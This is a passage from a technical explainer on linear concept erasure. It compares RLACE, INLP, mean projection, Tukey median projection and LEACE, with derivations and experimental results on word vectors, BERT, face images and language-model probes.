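P ← starting matrix in the Fantope with trace D − k
repeat T times:
    θ ← θ − α × gradient of the loss with respect to θ
    P ← P + α × gradient of the loss with respect to P
    P ← nearest matrix in the Fantope
V ← the D − k eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues
return orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by V
```

The gradient with respect to P is a weighted sum of the products θxᵀ over the training examples. Adding it to P pushes the examples' scores towards the wrong class, mainly by weakening P along the direction the classifier currently uses.

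The third step uses a formula from research on sparse principal component analysis. The program computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of P, subtracts the same number γ from every eigenvalue, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1:

new eigenvalue = min(max(λ − γ, 0), 1).

The eigenvectors stay the same, and the program chooses γ so that the new eigenvalues add up to the required trace. Because their sum never rises as γ grows, the program can find γ by bisection. It starts with one value that is too small and one that is too large, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and halves the interval.

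Suppose the representation has three dimensions and k = 1, so the trace of P must be 2. After a gradient step, the eigenvalues of P are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4. Clipping alone would give 1, 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 2.3. Subtracting γ = 0.15 first gives 1.15, 0.75 and 0.25, and clipping then gives 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 2. If the search ended here, the program would round these eigenvalues to 1, 1 and 0, keeping the first two eigenvectors and deleting the third.

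This rounding is needed to erase the concept, because a linear classifier can still use a direction unless its eigenvalue is exactly 0. For example, the matrix with eigenvalues 1, 0.75 and 0.25 shrinks the third direction to a quarter of its length, but a classifier can compensate by making its weight in that direction four times as large. In the run with k = 6, the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1, so rounding changed the matrix very little.

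For the word-vector experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They used the same gender-labelled words as in the INLP experiments but left out the neutral ones, and they trained on 7,350 of the remaining 15,000. The program ran for 50,000 iterations, updating the classifier once and the projection once in each. Each update used a batch of 128 words and a step size of 0.005. After every 1,000 batches, the program froze the projection, trained the classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. At the end, it returned the projection with the highest recorded loss.

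For biographies encoded by BERT, "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" first reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis. It ran RLACE on the first 100,000 of about 256,000 training examples for efficiency, and tested the result on all 98,344 test examples. Reducing the dimension also saves time, because RLACE needs the eigenvectors of P at every step. The time needed to compute them grows roughly with the cube of the dimension, so 300 dimensions take about a seventeenth as long as BERT's 768. The projection applies only to the reduced vectors, so a user who restored the other 468 dimensions could also restore information about gender.

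Ravfogel and colleagues also applied RLACE to photographs of faces, where the effect of the projection is visible. They treated each 50-by-50-pixel greyscale image as a vector of 2,500 brightness values and deleted one dimension per concept. After they erased "sunglasses", the faces appeared with sunglasses superimposed. The objective only requires that a classifier cannot tell the faces that originally had sunglasses from those that did not, so making everyone seem to wear sunglasses works as well as removing them.

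### Is the relaxed game convex–concave?

A game is convex–concave if its loss is convex in the minimising player's variables and concave in the maximising player's. Under mild conditions, the value of such a game is the same whichever order "max" and "min" come in, and known algorithms reliably find a solution. The first version of the RLACE paper called the relaxed game convex–concave and described the search for P as an "easy" concave problem. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* also calls the relaxation concave. In a corrected version of the RLACE paper from November 2024, Ravfogel and colleagues withdraw the claim and call the game convex–convex. They credit the correction to David Schneider-Joseph, who co-developed LEACE.

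The mistake is easy to check for a fixed classifier. The score θᵀPx is linear in P, so a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in P. Suppose an example of class A has a score of 2 under one projection and −2 under another. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for score s, the two losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. Halfway between the two projections, the score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A concave function would be at least 1.13 there, so the loss is not concave in P.

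This is not yet enough, because the projection is optimized against the best classifier for each P, not a fixed one. Let h(P) be the loss of the best linear classifier on data transformed by P. It remains to determine whether h is concave on the Fantope.

Suppose that P is invertible, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. For any classifier weights φ on the original data, the weights θ = P⁻¹φ give the same scores on the transformed data, because θᵀPx = φᵀx. The best attainable loss is therefore the same as without erasure, so h takes its lowest possible value at every invertible matrix in the Fantope. The value of h can be higher only at matrices that delete at least one direction completely, and these lie on the Fantope's boundary.

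A concave function cannot reach its minimum at an interior point unless it is constant. Let M be an invertible matrix in the interior, where h equals its minimum, and let P₁ be a matrix on the boundary where h is higher. Let P₂ be a point slightly beyond M on the line from P₁ through M. If h were concave, h(M) would be at least a weighted average of h(P₁) and h(P₂). But that average is above the minimum, because h(P₁) is above it and h(P₂) is not below it, so h is not concave.

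In the four-point example with squared loss, h is 4 for the projection that deletes (1, 2) and 1.56 for the one that deletes (2, −1). The average of these projections is ½I. If h were concave, its value at ½I would be at least 2.78, but it is 0 because a classifier with weights (2, 0) predicts every label exactly from the halved vectors.

The relaxation does not change the answer to the game, at least when θ is unconstrained. The eigenvalues of a matrix in the Fantope are at most 1 and add up to D − k, so at least D − k of them are above zero. The matrix therefore deletes at most k dimensions. Some true projection deletes those dimensions, plus others if there are fewer than k, and deleting more dimensions cannot make prediction easier. So no matrix in the Fantope can beat the best projection. The relaxation provides a connected region for gradient steps to move through, but it does not make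 the search a concave problem.

If the program trained the classifier to convergence after every change to P, the gradient with respect to P would be zero throughout the interior, where h is flat, and P would stop moving. The actual algorithm alternates between one small step for P and one for the classifier. When P shrinks a direction, the classifier hasn't yet enlarged its weights along that direction to compensate, so the current loss rises. This delay probably explains why the method works at all. In the BERT experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also used a small penalty on large weights, which limits how much the classifier can compensate. The check after every 1,000 batches is informative only if the program first rounds P to a true projection, because a fully trained classifier could otherwise undo the shrinking.

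RLACE is therefore not guaranteed to find the best projection. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that alternating gradient steps may not converge. They did not try more complex algorithms that guarantee convergence because their results were already good. In their experiments, removing one dimension was enough to bring gender prediction close to the majority baseline.

A user can still check a finished projection by training a new classifier on it to convergence. With P fixed, this training is a convex problem, so the classifier's final loss on the training data is the true value of h(P). If it equals the loss of the best constant prediction, no other projection could have done better. If it is lower, either the search failed or k is too small.

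### Adversarial training as a comparison

Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE with ordinary adversarial training, which changes the whole encoder. They fine-tuned BERT to predict professions from short biographies and added a second classifier that predicts gender from the same representation. During training they reversed the gradient of this second classifier before it reached the encoder, which pushed the encoder to make gender harder to predict. They tried a linear gender classifier and one with a hidden layer of 300 units.

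The training succeeded by the usual measure, since the built-in gender classifier's accuracy always fell below 55%, compared with 53.52% for guessing the majority gender. But new classifiers trained on the finished representations predicted gender with 99.40% accuracy when the adversary was linear and 98.01% when it had a hidden layer. Elazar and Goldberg had found a less severe version of this failure in 2018.

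The paper's results table gives a gender accuracy of 85.42% for BERT fine-tuned without an adversary, but this figure probably comes from a poorly trained classifier or an error. The same table gives 96.30% for the same model after one round of INLP, and a projection cannot add linearly readable information. The 85.42% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that adversarial training made gender easier to predict. The results for the adversarially trained models still show that almost all the information about gender remained.

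An adversarially trained encoder with millions of adjustable weights can move information about gender to directions that the current adversary doesn't use, where a new classifier can find it. RLACE's projection can only shrink or delete directions, so it can't move the concept to new ones. Once RLACE has rounded the projection, no classifier can use the deleted components, although RLACE can still delete the wrong directions.

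### RLACE and INLP in a wider family of edits

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) treats RLACE as one member of a larger class of methods. It gives each concept a score for how well a probe can predict it. The score is the loss of the best constant answer minus the loss of the best probe, so it is zero when the representation doesn't help. A second score measures how much each pair of concepts interfere with each other, for example by how much harder one becomes to predict after the other is erased. The user specifies an edit by setting target values for these scores, and the program trains a transformation of the representations to reach them.

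Pont and Garth recover RLACE by using a single binary concept, a linear probe with logistic loss, a target score of zero and no conditions on interference. The loss of the best constant prediction does not depend on the transformation P, so minimizing the score means maximizing the loss of the best probe, which is the RLACE objective. If both problems allow the same set of matrices, they have the same solutions.

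As Pont and Garth point out, the equivalence concerns only the objective, and the two methods may optimise it differently. The problem of the flat interior also carries over. If the program fits a new probe to convergence at every step and P ranges over the Fantope, every invertible P gets the same score, which provides no gradient.

INLP fits the framework less neatly. Pont and Garth call it a "hard sequential counterpart" of this special case rather than an instance of it. Both procedures alternate between fitting a probe and changing the representation. But INLP deletes the probe's direction completely in each round, while their method takes a small step that lowers the concept's score. INLP's rounds also don't jointly optimise a single objective.

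RLACE's objective does not include the main task, so only the limit of k dimensions protects other information. If two projections erase the concept equally well, the objective does not favor the one that does less damage. Pont and Garth can add a target that preserves the main task's score, or reduce that task's interference with the concept before applying RLACE or another eraser.

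## How many dimensions does each method remove in practice?

In the published experiments on gender, RLACE brings the accuracy of linear probes close to the majority baseline by removing one dimension, while INLP needs to remove between 14 and about 100. The INLP count varies with the data, the classifier and how close to the baseline the experimenters want the accuracy to be.

### Gender in word vectors

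In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. This lowered the accuracy with which a linear SVM could tell male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, the differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man", lowered it to 80.7%. The researchers concluded that word vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would find hard to think of.

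The comparison may favour INLP, because each round can remove more than one dimension. The SVM in these experiments had three classes, since the training data also included neutral words. If it had one row of weights per class, each round could remove up to three dimensions. Ten rounds could then have removed up to 30 dimensions, and 35 rounds up to 105.

In the 2022 RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues used the same words without the neutral ones, so each round of INLP removed one dimension. They removed between 1 and 20 dimensions with each method, ran each experiment five times, and tested the results with a new logistic regression. RLACE lowered the classifier's accuracy to almost 50% at every setting, even when it removed only one dimension. INLP had not lowered it to the baseline after removing 20 dimensions.

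They also removed up to ten of the main directions of variation among the ten hand-picked differences and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 80.7% accuracy reported in 2020. Ten such directions span the same space as the ten differences (or one dimension less, if the program centres the differences first), so removing them should have lowered accuracy by about as much. The two papers use different training data and test classifiers, which may explain the discrepancy.

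### Biographies and faces

The gap between the methods is larger for biographies encoded by BERT. The table shows the accuracy of a newly trained linear gender classifier. In the 2022 experiments, which reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions, the majority baseline is 53.52%.

| Representations | Before erasure | RLACE, 1 dimension | RLACE, 100 dimensions | INLP, 1 dimension | INLP, 100 dimensions |
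|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not fine-tuned | 99.32% | 52.48% | 52.77% | 98.98% | 53.21% |
| BERT, fine-tuned to predict professions | 96.89% | 54.59% | 54.33% | 93.52% | 53.04% |

The first round of INLP had almost no effect on the original BERT vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues report that INLP needs about 100 rounds, which delete a third of the space, to do what RLACE does by removing one dimension.

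On the fine-tuned model, RLACE left the classifier about one percentage point above the baseline. Removing 99 more dimensions barely changed this, so the gap is probably not due to removing too few dimensions. The gap is also not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.66 points when one dimension was removed.

The INLP paper of 2020 used even more rounds on the same biographies, with different numbers for three kinds of input:

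| Input | Classifiers trained | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | Logistic regression |
| Sums of FastText word vectors | 150 | Linear SVM |
| BERT vectors | 300 | Linear SVM |

Each of these classifiers distinguishes two genders, so each removes at most one dimension. Together they remove up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions. For word counts, they remove only a tiny fraction of the dimensions, because the code by Ravfogel and colleagues sets a vocabulary size of 250,000.

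The researchers chose these settings, and the numbers do not show how many rounds were necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues used the variant that trains each classifier within one profession. They judged the result by how well and how fairly a classifier predicted professions, and did not report the accuracy of a new gender probe after each round.

RLACE also needed to remove only one dimension from data that no neural network had processed. In the experiment with photographs of faces, Ravfogel and colleagues separately erased six attributes: glasses, smiles, moustaches, beards, baldness and hats. For each attribute, removing one dimension brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of the majority baseline.

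### Fourteen rounds or more than twenty?

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP with mean projection, which removes the direction between the two class means. On male- and female-biased words, one mean projection lowered classification accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%.

They repeated the comparison with neutral words as a third class, where guessing is 33.3% accurate. With three class means, there were two directions to remove, from the neutral mean to each of the others. Removing them lowered the accuracy to 34.18%. INLP lowered it to 39.9% after six rounds and 34.9% after twelve.

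The 14 rounds for two classes conflict with the RLACE paper, in which INLP was still above the baseline after 20. Both experiments use nearly the same data:

| | Haghighatkhah and colleagues | Ravfogel and colleagues, RLACE paper |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 300-dimensional GloVe, 150,000 most common words | 300-dimensional GloVe |
| Labelled words | 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased | The same numbers, selected in the same way |
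| Data split | From the INLP paper | From the INLP paper, without neutral words |
| Classifier | Linear SVM with the INLP paper's settings and random seeds | Logistic regression for the final test |
| INLP result | 50.51% after 14 rounds | Above the baseline after 20 rounds |

The vectors are unlikely to be the cause. Haghighatkhah and colleagues name the same GloVe file that the INLP code downloads, and the RLACE paper takes its training and test words from the INLP paper.

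The classifier that INLP trains is a more likely explanation, since its type and regularisation affect which directions INLP removes. The classifier used for testing also matters, because a logistic regression may find a weak signal that an SVM misses.

The standard for reaching the baseline may also differ between the two papers. The test set has 4,500 words, so a guessing classifier's accuracy varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, and a score of 50.51% is within that range. If INLP levelled off at 52% in the other experiment, researchers could disagree about whether the concept had been erased.

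An experiment that changed only the classifier could answer the question. The number of INLP rounds needed to erase gender from these vectors is still uncertain, but both papers put it above ten. Both also found that removing one well-chosen direction is enough.

### Concepts with many classes

The number of dimensions INLP removes grows quickly when a concept has many classes, because each round can remove up to one dimension per class. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues on three grammatical properties: a word's dependency relation (such as being the subject of a verb), its fine-grained part of speech, and its coarse part of speech.

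| | Dependency relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Majority baseline | 11.44% | 13.22% | 31.76% |
| Accuracy before erasure | 76.77% | 90.04% | 92.44% |
| Directions listed for INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 9.73% | 10.79% | 33.91% |
| Directions listed for mean projection | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Accuracy after mean projection | 14.33% | 16.66% | 24.06% |

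Each INLP count is the number of rounds (19, 17 and 20) multiplied by the number of classes. LEACE, the closed-form method of Belrose and colleagues, has the same listed counts as mean projection and similar accuracies.

For two of the properties, mean projection left the probe about three points above the baseline, while INLP pushed it below. Differences this small are not very informative, because the probes were not the best possible linear classifiers. After mean projection, the probe for coarse parts of speech scored almost eight points less than it would have by always guessing the most common label.

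The listed counts also overstate how much INLP removed. The 779 directions for dependency relations, like the 820 in the original study, exceed BERT's 768 coordinates. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the actual loss by computing the rank of the test data before and after erasure. The following figures come from a second version of the experiment, in which BERT predicted each masked word from its context. The rank before erasure was 760.

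| | Dependency relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP: directions listed | 738 | 900 | 240 |
| INLP: fall in rank | 425 | 440 | 210 |
| Mean projection: directions listed | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Mean projection: fall in rank | 33 | 37 | 4 |
| LEACE: fall in rank | 32 | 34 | 10 |

For the two properties with the most classes, only about half of INLP's listed directions reduced the rank. The rest must have overlapped with directions already removed.

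The listed counts for mean projection are slightly too high as well. The method computes one direction per class, from the mean of all other classes to the mean of that class. Each direction is a linear combination of the others, so 41 classes give at most 40 independent directions.

The rank measurements are imprecise. For coarse parts of speech in the unmasked experiment, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues list a change of −17 after mean projection, which would mean that the rank rose. A projection cannot raise the rank of the data, so this figure must be an error, numerical or otherwise. An error of that size would still be small compared with the difference between INLP's 425 and mean projection's 33.

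### Correct and incorrect answers

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a different concept, whether the answer a language model has just read is correct. The researchers gave each model a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A linear probe then classified the answers as correct or incorrect from the hidden state at the last token.

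They report the probe's performance as AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Before erasure | RLACE, one direction | INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
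| Qwen2 7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

RLACE again needed to remove only one direction, while INLP left a good deal of information after removing 32. The difference is largest in the three newer models.

Overfitting may partly explain INLP's poor result. On GPT-2, the first probe had an AUC of 1.00 on its training data, far above the 0.766 in the table. Some of the directions INLP removed may therefore have reflected accidents of the training sample, and removing those does little to stop a probe from working on new questions.

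### From counts to claims about encoding

All these experiments measure how well a newly trained probe predicts the concept after a projection has removed a certain number of dimensions. The papers' conclusions about how many dimensions encode the concept require further assumptions.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues contrasted this with their finding that removing a one-dimensional subspace "exhaustively removes the gender concept". The measurements behind the two statements are compatible because many perpendicular directions can each help to predict gender, as INLP shows, even when deleting one particular direction makes all the remaining ones useless to a linear classifier, as RLACE shows can happen. In the earlier example with four points, both coordinates help to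 predict the class, yet deleting the direction (1, 2) is enough to erase it.

INLP's count is an upper bound on how many dimensions must be removed. If a run reaches the baseline after 14 rounds, then removing 14 dimensions is enough, but fewer might be enough if the directions were chosen differently.

RLACE removes one dimension to erase gender, but this count reflects the number of classes more than anything about the model. For any concept with two values, deleting the direction between the class means achieves linear guardedness on the data used to compute those means. This is true of raw pixels and even of randomly assigned labels, so the count does not show that a model stores gender in a single dimension.

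Cho and colleagues obtained two further counts for answer correctness. For the first, they trained probes on different numbers of partial least squares directions. The probes did best with two to eight directions and worse with more. This shows how many dimensions help a probe with limited training data, not how many must be removed.

Cho and colleagues' other count comes from distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace where swapping the hidden state's component between correct and incorrect answers should reverse the prediction. Performance peaked at one to five dimensions, and they describe this as a limit on the number of dimensions with a causal role.

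The evidence for that limit is weak. In all five models, a single dimension came within 0.011 AUC of the best result, so the location of the peak may be due to chance. The swaps were also made in stored hidden states and had to reverse a trained classifier's prediction, so the result does not show how many dimensions the language model itself uses when it answers a question.

The number of dimensions that must be removed also depends on the kind of probe. In an experiment on 300-dimensional vectors in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE removed one dimension, which is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting the concept on the data used to fit LEACE. The paper's probe still predicted the concept with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% before erasure and 50% for guessing. After an orthogonal projection that kept only 125 of the 300 dimensions, the accuracy was 80.9%.

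## Why can one dimension be enough when INLP takes dozens?

A linear classifier can gain from a representation only if the classes have different means. With two classes, it is therefore enough to delete one direction, the difference between the two means. INLP instead deletes the direction that best predicts the concept. This is usually a different direction, because a classifier's weights are larger on coordinates where the classes overlap little, so each round of INLP leaves part of the difference between the means for the next classifier to use.

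### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that representations are linearly guarded, under the loss definition, exactly when every class has the same mean.

Suppose first that every class has the same mean μ, and let b + Wx be any linear predictor. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for every class is b + Wμ. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the predictor's average loss on each class is at least the loss from always predicting b + Wμ. The predictor therefore cannot beat the best constant prediction.

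For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. The best constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data, pᵢ. If this is optimal, moving the weights slightly away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the gradient at zero weights must vanish. For the weights of class i, the gradient is the average of (pᵢ − zᵢ)x, where zᵢ is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else. This average is

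pᵢμ − pᵢμᵢ = pᵢ(μ − μᵢ),

which is zero only if μᵢ = μ.

Conversely, if a logistic regression trained to convergence cannot beat a constant predictor on some data, then no linear predictor can beat one on that data under any other convex loss.

The theorem also determines which linear maps erase a concept. The map x → Px + b moves the mean of class i to Pμᵢ + b. The new means are equal exactly when P sends every difference between two class means to zero. For two classes, P has to delete one direction, δ = μ₁ − μ₂. For k classes, it has to delete at most k − 1 directions, because the differences between k means span at most k − 1 dimensions. If three class means lie on one line, for example, deleting one direction is enough.

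The restriction to convex losses matters because in the earlier example with four clusters, a linear classifier reached 75% accuracy even though the means were equal. He and colleagues add that when the means are equal, a linear score can still be useful under AUC, which depends on how the score ranks pairs of examples.

### The best predictor and the mean difference

In a simple example, two equally common classes are normally distributed with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so δ = (2, 2). Within each class the coordinates are independent, with variance 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The means are equally far apart in both coordinates, but the second coordinate is much noisier.

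The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance. The weights here are (2/1, 2/9), which point along (9, 1), and the classifier's accuracy is 85.4%. INLP deletes this direction, leaving only the component along (1, −9), which is mostly the second coordinate. The means are still 1.77 apart along this component, compared with 2.83 originally, and the standard deviation is 2.98, so a new classifier reaches 61.6% accuracy.

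Deleting (1, 1), the direction of the mean difference, leaves the component along (1, −1). In that direction, both classes have mean 0 and the same variance, so the best accuracy is 50%.

The classifier gives the second coordinate little weight because noise makes it a poor predictor. But an eraser still has to remove the difference between the means in that coordinate, since a later classifier can use whatever remains. The classifier's direction lines up with the mean difference δ only when δ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

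### Counting the rounds

For probes that use least squares, the number of rounds INLP needs has an exact answer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representations, and assume that it is invertible. The first probe's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. (The direction is the same whether Σ describes the whole dataset or the spread within the classes.)

Now let V be the space of directions deleted so far. The next probe minimises the squared error over weights w perpendicular to V. With δ scaled suitably, the gradient of the error is proportional to Σw − δ. At the minimum, this vector must lie in V, because otherwise a small step perpendicular to V would lower the error. So Σw = δ + v for some v in V, and

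w = Σ⁻¹δ + Σ⁻¹v.

After one round, V consists of the multiples of Σ⁻¹δ, so Σ⁻¹v is a multiple of Σ⁻²δ. The second probe is therefore a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ. By the same argument, n rounds delete the space spanned by Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ⁿδ.

The concept is guarded once this space contains δ itself, which means that some combination

a₁Σ⁻¹δ + a₂Σ⁻²δ + … + aₙΣ⁻ⁿδ

equals δ. Split δ into its components in the eigenspaces of Σ, the sets of directions that share an eigenvalue. The combination multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by a₁/λ + a₂/λ² + … + aₙ/λⁿ. This factor has to equal 1 for every eigenvalue at which δ has a nonzero component. As an equation in 1/λ, it is a polynomial of degree at most n and has at most n solutions, so n rounds can deal with at most n distinct eigenvalues. Suitable coefficients always exist for n eigenvalues. Exact guardedness therefore takes as many rounds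 as there are distinct eigenvalues whose eigenspaces δ touches.

In the example, δ has components along both axes and the variances differ, so INLP needs two rounds and deletes the whole plane. If both variances were 1, one round would be enough. In real data the eigenvalues are almost always distinct and δ has at least a small component along each eigenvector. INLP with least squares would then need 300 rounds to guard a concept exactly in 300-dimensional word vectors, which would reduce the vectors to zero. The same holds for logistic regression if the classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance matrix, because its weights then point in the same direction as those of least squares.

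Accuracy can approach the baseline much sooner. If the variances in the example were 1 and 1.05, accuracy after the first round would be 51.4%. A test on 1,000 points could not reliably distinguish this from guessing, although exact guardedness would still require a second round.

More generally, let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the within-class covariance matrix. A standard bound for sequences of this kind states that after n rounds the distance between the means is at most

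2 × ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ⁿ

times the original distance. For κ = 9, ten rounds reduce it to 0.2% or less, however many dimensions the data have. For κ = 100, the bound is still 3.6% after 20 rounds. Representations whose variances differ widely can therefore take dozens of rounds. What remains also tends to lie in noisy directions, where a given distance between the means helps a classifier less.

Regularisation also changes the number of dimensions INLP removes. If the weights are penalised by c times their squared length, they are proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ, so a heavy penalty turns them towards δ. In the example with variances 1 and 9, a penalty of c = 100 would lower the accuracy after one round from 61.6% to 50.9%.

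### Why the authors expected INLP to be optimal

In the RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues say their 2020 view that gender needs many directions came from observing that several perpendicular classifiers could each approximately separate the classes.

The RLACE paper began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of both papers, has said that the contrary result surprised the researchers. The proof would have required that the directions that do not encode a concept are those perpendicular to the direction that encodes it most clearly. This holds for objectives such as explained variance and correlation, as the exact solution for Rayleigh quotients shows, but not for classification. In the example above, (9, 1) encodes the class most clearly, but the perpendicular direction (1, −9) also encodes it.

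Ravfogel also notes that INLP needs many dimensions even on its own training data, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

### Boundary points and class means

The experiments on word vectors used support vector machines (SVMs), to which the least-squares formula does not apply. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain this case geometrically. When a hyperplane can separate the classes, the SVM's boundary depends only on points on each class's convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains the class), while the class means depend on every point.

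Deleting the SVM's direction guarantees little more than that no linear classifier will be perfect afterwards. In the INLP example, class A's points are at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and class B's are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). If each class has ten points, the SVM's weights are (1, 0) however the points are split between the class's two locations. But the best accuracy after deleting the direction (1, 0) is 55% if nine points are at each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and 95% if nine are at each of (1, 4) and (−1, −4).

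Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed mean projection, which projects out the direction μ₁ − μ₂, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. It needs no training. For k classes, it removes k − 1 such differences. Belrose and colleagues later showed that this guarantees linear guardedness, which the 2022 paper had demonstrated only in experiments. For two classes, mean projection is the same as spectral attribute removal, which deletes the directions with the greatest covariance between representations and labels.

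A probe trained on the same data used to compute the means will always fail, so its failure can help check the program but isn't evidence about new examples.

### Outliers and the Tukey median

A few distant points can pull a mean away from most of its class. In the version of the example with nine points at (1, 4) and one at (1, 0), the mean of class A is (1, 3.6), and the mean of class B is (−1, −3.6). Mean projection removes the direction (1, 3.6) and leaves the component along (3.6, −1). The value of 3.6x₁ − x₂ is −0.4 for nine points of class A and 3.6 for the tenth. For class B, it is 0.4 for nine points and −3.6 for the tenth. Both classes now have a mean of 0, so logistic regression can't do better than predicting 50% everywhere, but a threshold at 0 labels 18 of the 20 points correctly.

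For such cases, Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a second method that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a median for data in several dimensions. Every line through a point q (in higher dimensions, every hyperplane) divides the space into two halves. The Tukey depth of q is the smallest number of data points in any such half, counting points on the line, and a Tukey median is a point with the greatest depth. Tukey median projection deletes the direction between the medians of the two classes.

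In the example the medians are (1, 4) and (−1, −4), each with a depth of 9.

| Direction deleted | Chosen by | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | SVM | 95% |
| (1, 3.6) | Class means | 90% |
| (1, 4) | Tukey medians | 55% |

After Tukey median projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two depths. The projection moves both medians to the same point. If we shift the classifier's boundary, without turning it, until it passes through this point, then by the definition of depth each side contains at least as many points of each class as the smaller depth. Both classes therefore have at least that many points on the wrong side. Shifting the boundary back can correct the errors in one class but not in the other. In the example, this minimum is nine errors out of 20, which matches the actual number.

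In many dimensions the guarantee is weak. For n points in d dimensions, the greatest depth is at least n/(d + 1). With 7,500 words per class in 300 dimensions, that guarantees only 25 errors among 15,000 words, which allows an accuracy of 99.8%. No method that deletes a single direction can guarantee more errors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct data of this size for which, whichever direction is deleted, some linear classifier makes at most 25 errors. For two classes, one dimension is therefore always enough under the loss definition of guardedness, but not always under the accuracy definition.

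Computing a Tukey median in 300 dimensions is also very slow, and faster approximations can find points with much smaller depth. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend mean projection in practice and tested only that method. Most points in real classes lie fairly near the mean, and on their word vectors mean projection brought accuracy close to 50%.

### What RLACE is searching for

The equal-means theorem gives the exact solution of the RLACE game for a two-valued concept if the classifier has a constant term. Under the logistic loss, a projection raises the classifier's loss to the ceiling, the loss of the best constant answer, exactly when it makes the class means equal. If the projection may delete only one direction, that direction must be δ. The mean projection is therefore the unique optimum for k = 1.

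Gradient steps may only approximate this solution. On BERT representations of biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that RLACE's result was very close to LEACE's, but only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it needs only means and covariances.

For k greater than 1, the optimum is no longer unique, because any k-dimensional subspace that contains δ is optimal. If RLACE deletes 100 dimensions to erase gender, its objective determines only one of them, and the other 99 can be any directions.

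The constant term matters when the data are not centred and the classes differ in size. Without it, the classifier's gradient at zero weights is proportional to n₁μ₁ − n₂μ₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes, and the optimal projection deletes this direction instead of the mean difference. Suppose class A has mean (3, 1) and is three times as common as class B, which has mean (1, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0), but the game without a constant term deletes 3 × (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (8, 2). Afterwards, x₁ − 4x₂ still averages −1 in class A and −3 in class B, and an ordinary probe with a constant term can use this difference to predict the class. Subtracting the overall mean from the data first avoids the problem.

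### LEACE and oblique projections

A projection that guards a two-valued concept has to send δ to zero, but the theorem doesn't specify where the other vectors should go. Mean projection moves each point to the nearest position on the plane perpendicular to δ. LEACE uses the remaining freedom to make the average squared change as small as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the data, which means that it rescales and rotates them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that join the class means after whitening. It picks out the part of the whitened vector that has to go. W⁺ converts this part back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x. (W⁺ is the inverse of W, or the pseudoinverse if the data do not vary in some direction.)

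For two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

The vector w holds the weights of the least-squares classifier. LEACE measures each point's score along w, as the first round of INLP would, but then moves the point along δ.

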